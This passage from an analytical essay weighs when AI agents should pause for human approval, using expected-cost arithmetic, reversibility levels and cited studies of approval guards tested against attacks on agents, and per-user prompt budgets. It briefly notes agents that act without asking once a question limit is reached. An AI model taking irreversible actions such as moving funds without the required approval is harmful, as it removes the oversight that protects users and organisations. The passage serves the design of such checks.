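Suppose the chance of undoing a harmful action (g) is 95%, undoing it costs $20 (U), and the harm if it isn't undone (H) is still $2,000. The expected harm then falls from $2,000 to $119. If a prompt costs $0.20 and the user catches half of the dangerous actions, asking is worthwhile when the risk is above 1 in 5,000 for an irreversible action, or about 1 in 300 for the reversible one.

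For work that consists mostly of low-stakes decisions, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) recommends agents that ask only when they get stuck or need approval for a consequential action. It acknowledges that consequential actions are hard to identify reliably. Reversibility is a more concrete test. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or the compensation would be prohibitively expensive. It also notes that nobody can recover the time and tokens already spent, so U is never quite zero.

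Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a guard that uses five levels of reversibility to decide when to ask for approval (*Can You Undo It?*). In recorded runs, it would have asked in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data. The guard added only nine approval points across 1,209 benign runs. Because there were only 29 attacks, the results are compatible with a miss rate of around 10%.

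Waghmare and Sufi found that whether an action can be reversed depends on what the system saved beforehand and what changed afterwards. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that the system save enough information before any destructive action to restore the previous state, and that a human approve irreversible actions outside the system. Human approval is necessary because the ability to reverse payments, deletions and similar actions is rare, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found. Restoring a file also doesn't undo a leak if someone has already copied its contents.

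### Objections to adding everything up

An organisation can choose a design without knowing exactly how often rare, severe harm will occur, even though the estimate strongly affects the expected cost. In the payment example, changing q from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 reduces the expected harm without a check from $200 to $20 per task, a bigger change than all the other costs combined. But with a harm of $200,000, blocking costs less than asking if more than about one task in 92,000 includes a dangerous action, so the organisation only has to judge whether the true rate is above that level. Zhang and colleagues deal with the unknown value of a user's attention in the same way, by reporting the price at which two designs would be equally good.

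A break-even point doesn't help if a single loss would be ruinous. The formula treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $200,000 the same as a certain loss of $200, but only the first could bankrupt a small company. Some limits therefore have to be fixed, however much time a looser rule would save. Hsu and colleagues set such limits in financial services with pass-or-fail conditions. If an agent fails one, the organisation can't certify it, even if its average performance is high.

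Hsu and colleagues also have organisations list the types of action that an agent may never take. Of their 12 types, they call three irreversible: moving funds, filing regulatory documents, and changing access rights or infrastructure. An organisation could require a second person's approval for these three and leave the rest to the cost comparison. The list has to stay short, or the agent will ask about almost everything.

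Another objection is that the total does not show who bears the costs. Suppose the user in the first setting bears all the waiting, prompts and lost tasks but only 5% of the harm, while the employer or its customers bear the rest. Turning on the check reduces the total from $2.00 to $1.60 per task but raises the user's share from $0.10 to about $0.56. The user then has good reason to turn it off, as one would expect from Herley's argument.

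The remedy is to measure the burden on each group separately and shift some of it between groups. For example, the employer could pay for more precise labels instead of making employees answer more prompts. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes separate budgets for interruptions, questions and privacy losses, set by the user or the institution. Separate budgets prevent a large saving for one group from justifying an unlimited burden on another.

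Averages can also mislead when a few users get most of the prompts. Suppose 100 users average ten prompts per session, but 90 of them see two and the other ten see 82. On the curve above, the first group catches 49% of dangerous actions and the second catches 9%. If dangerous actions are distributed in proportion to prompts, users as a whole catch 16%, compared with the 45% predicted from the average of ten prompts. This pattern is plausible because people who handle a lot of outside data are likely to see both more prompts and more attacks.

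Organisations can report the distribution of prompts and set a limit for each person. Zhang and colleagues found that limiting agents to one to three clarifying questions reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Those agents continue without asking once they reach the limit, which would be dangerous for security prompts. Zhang and colleagues exempt mandatory confirmations from the limit. When a user reaches a limit on security prompts, the agent should block further risky actions or save them for later review.
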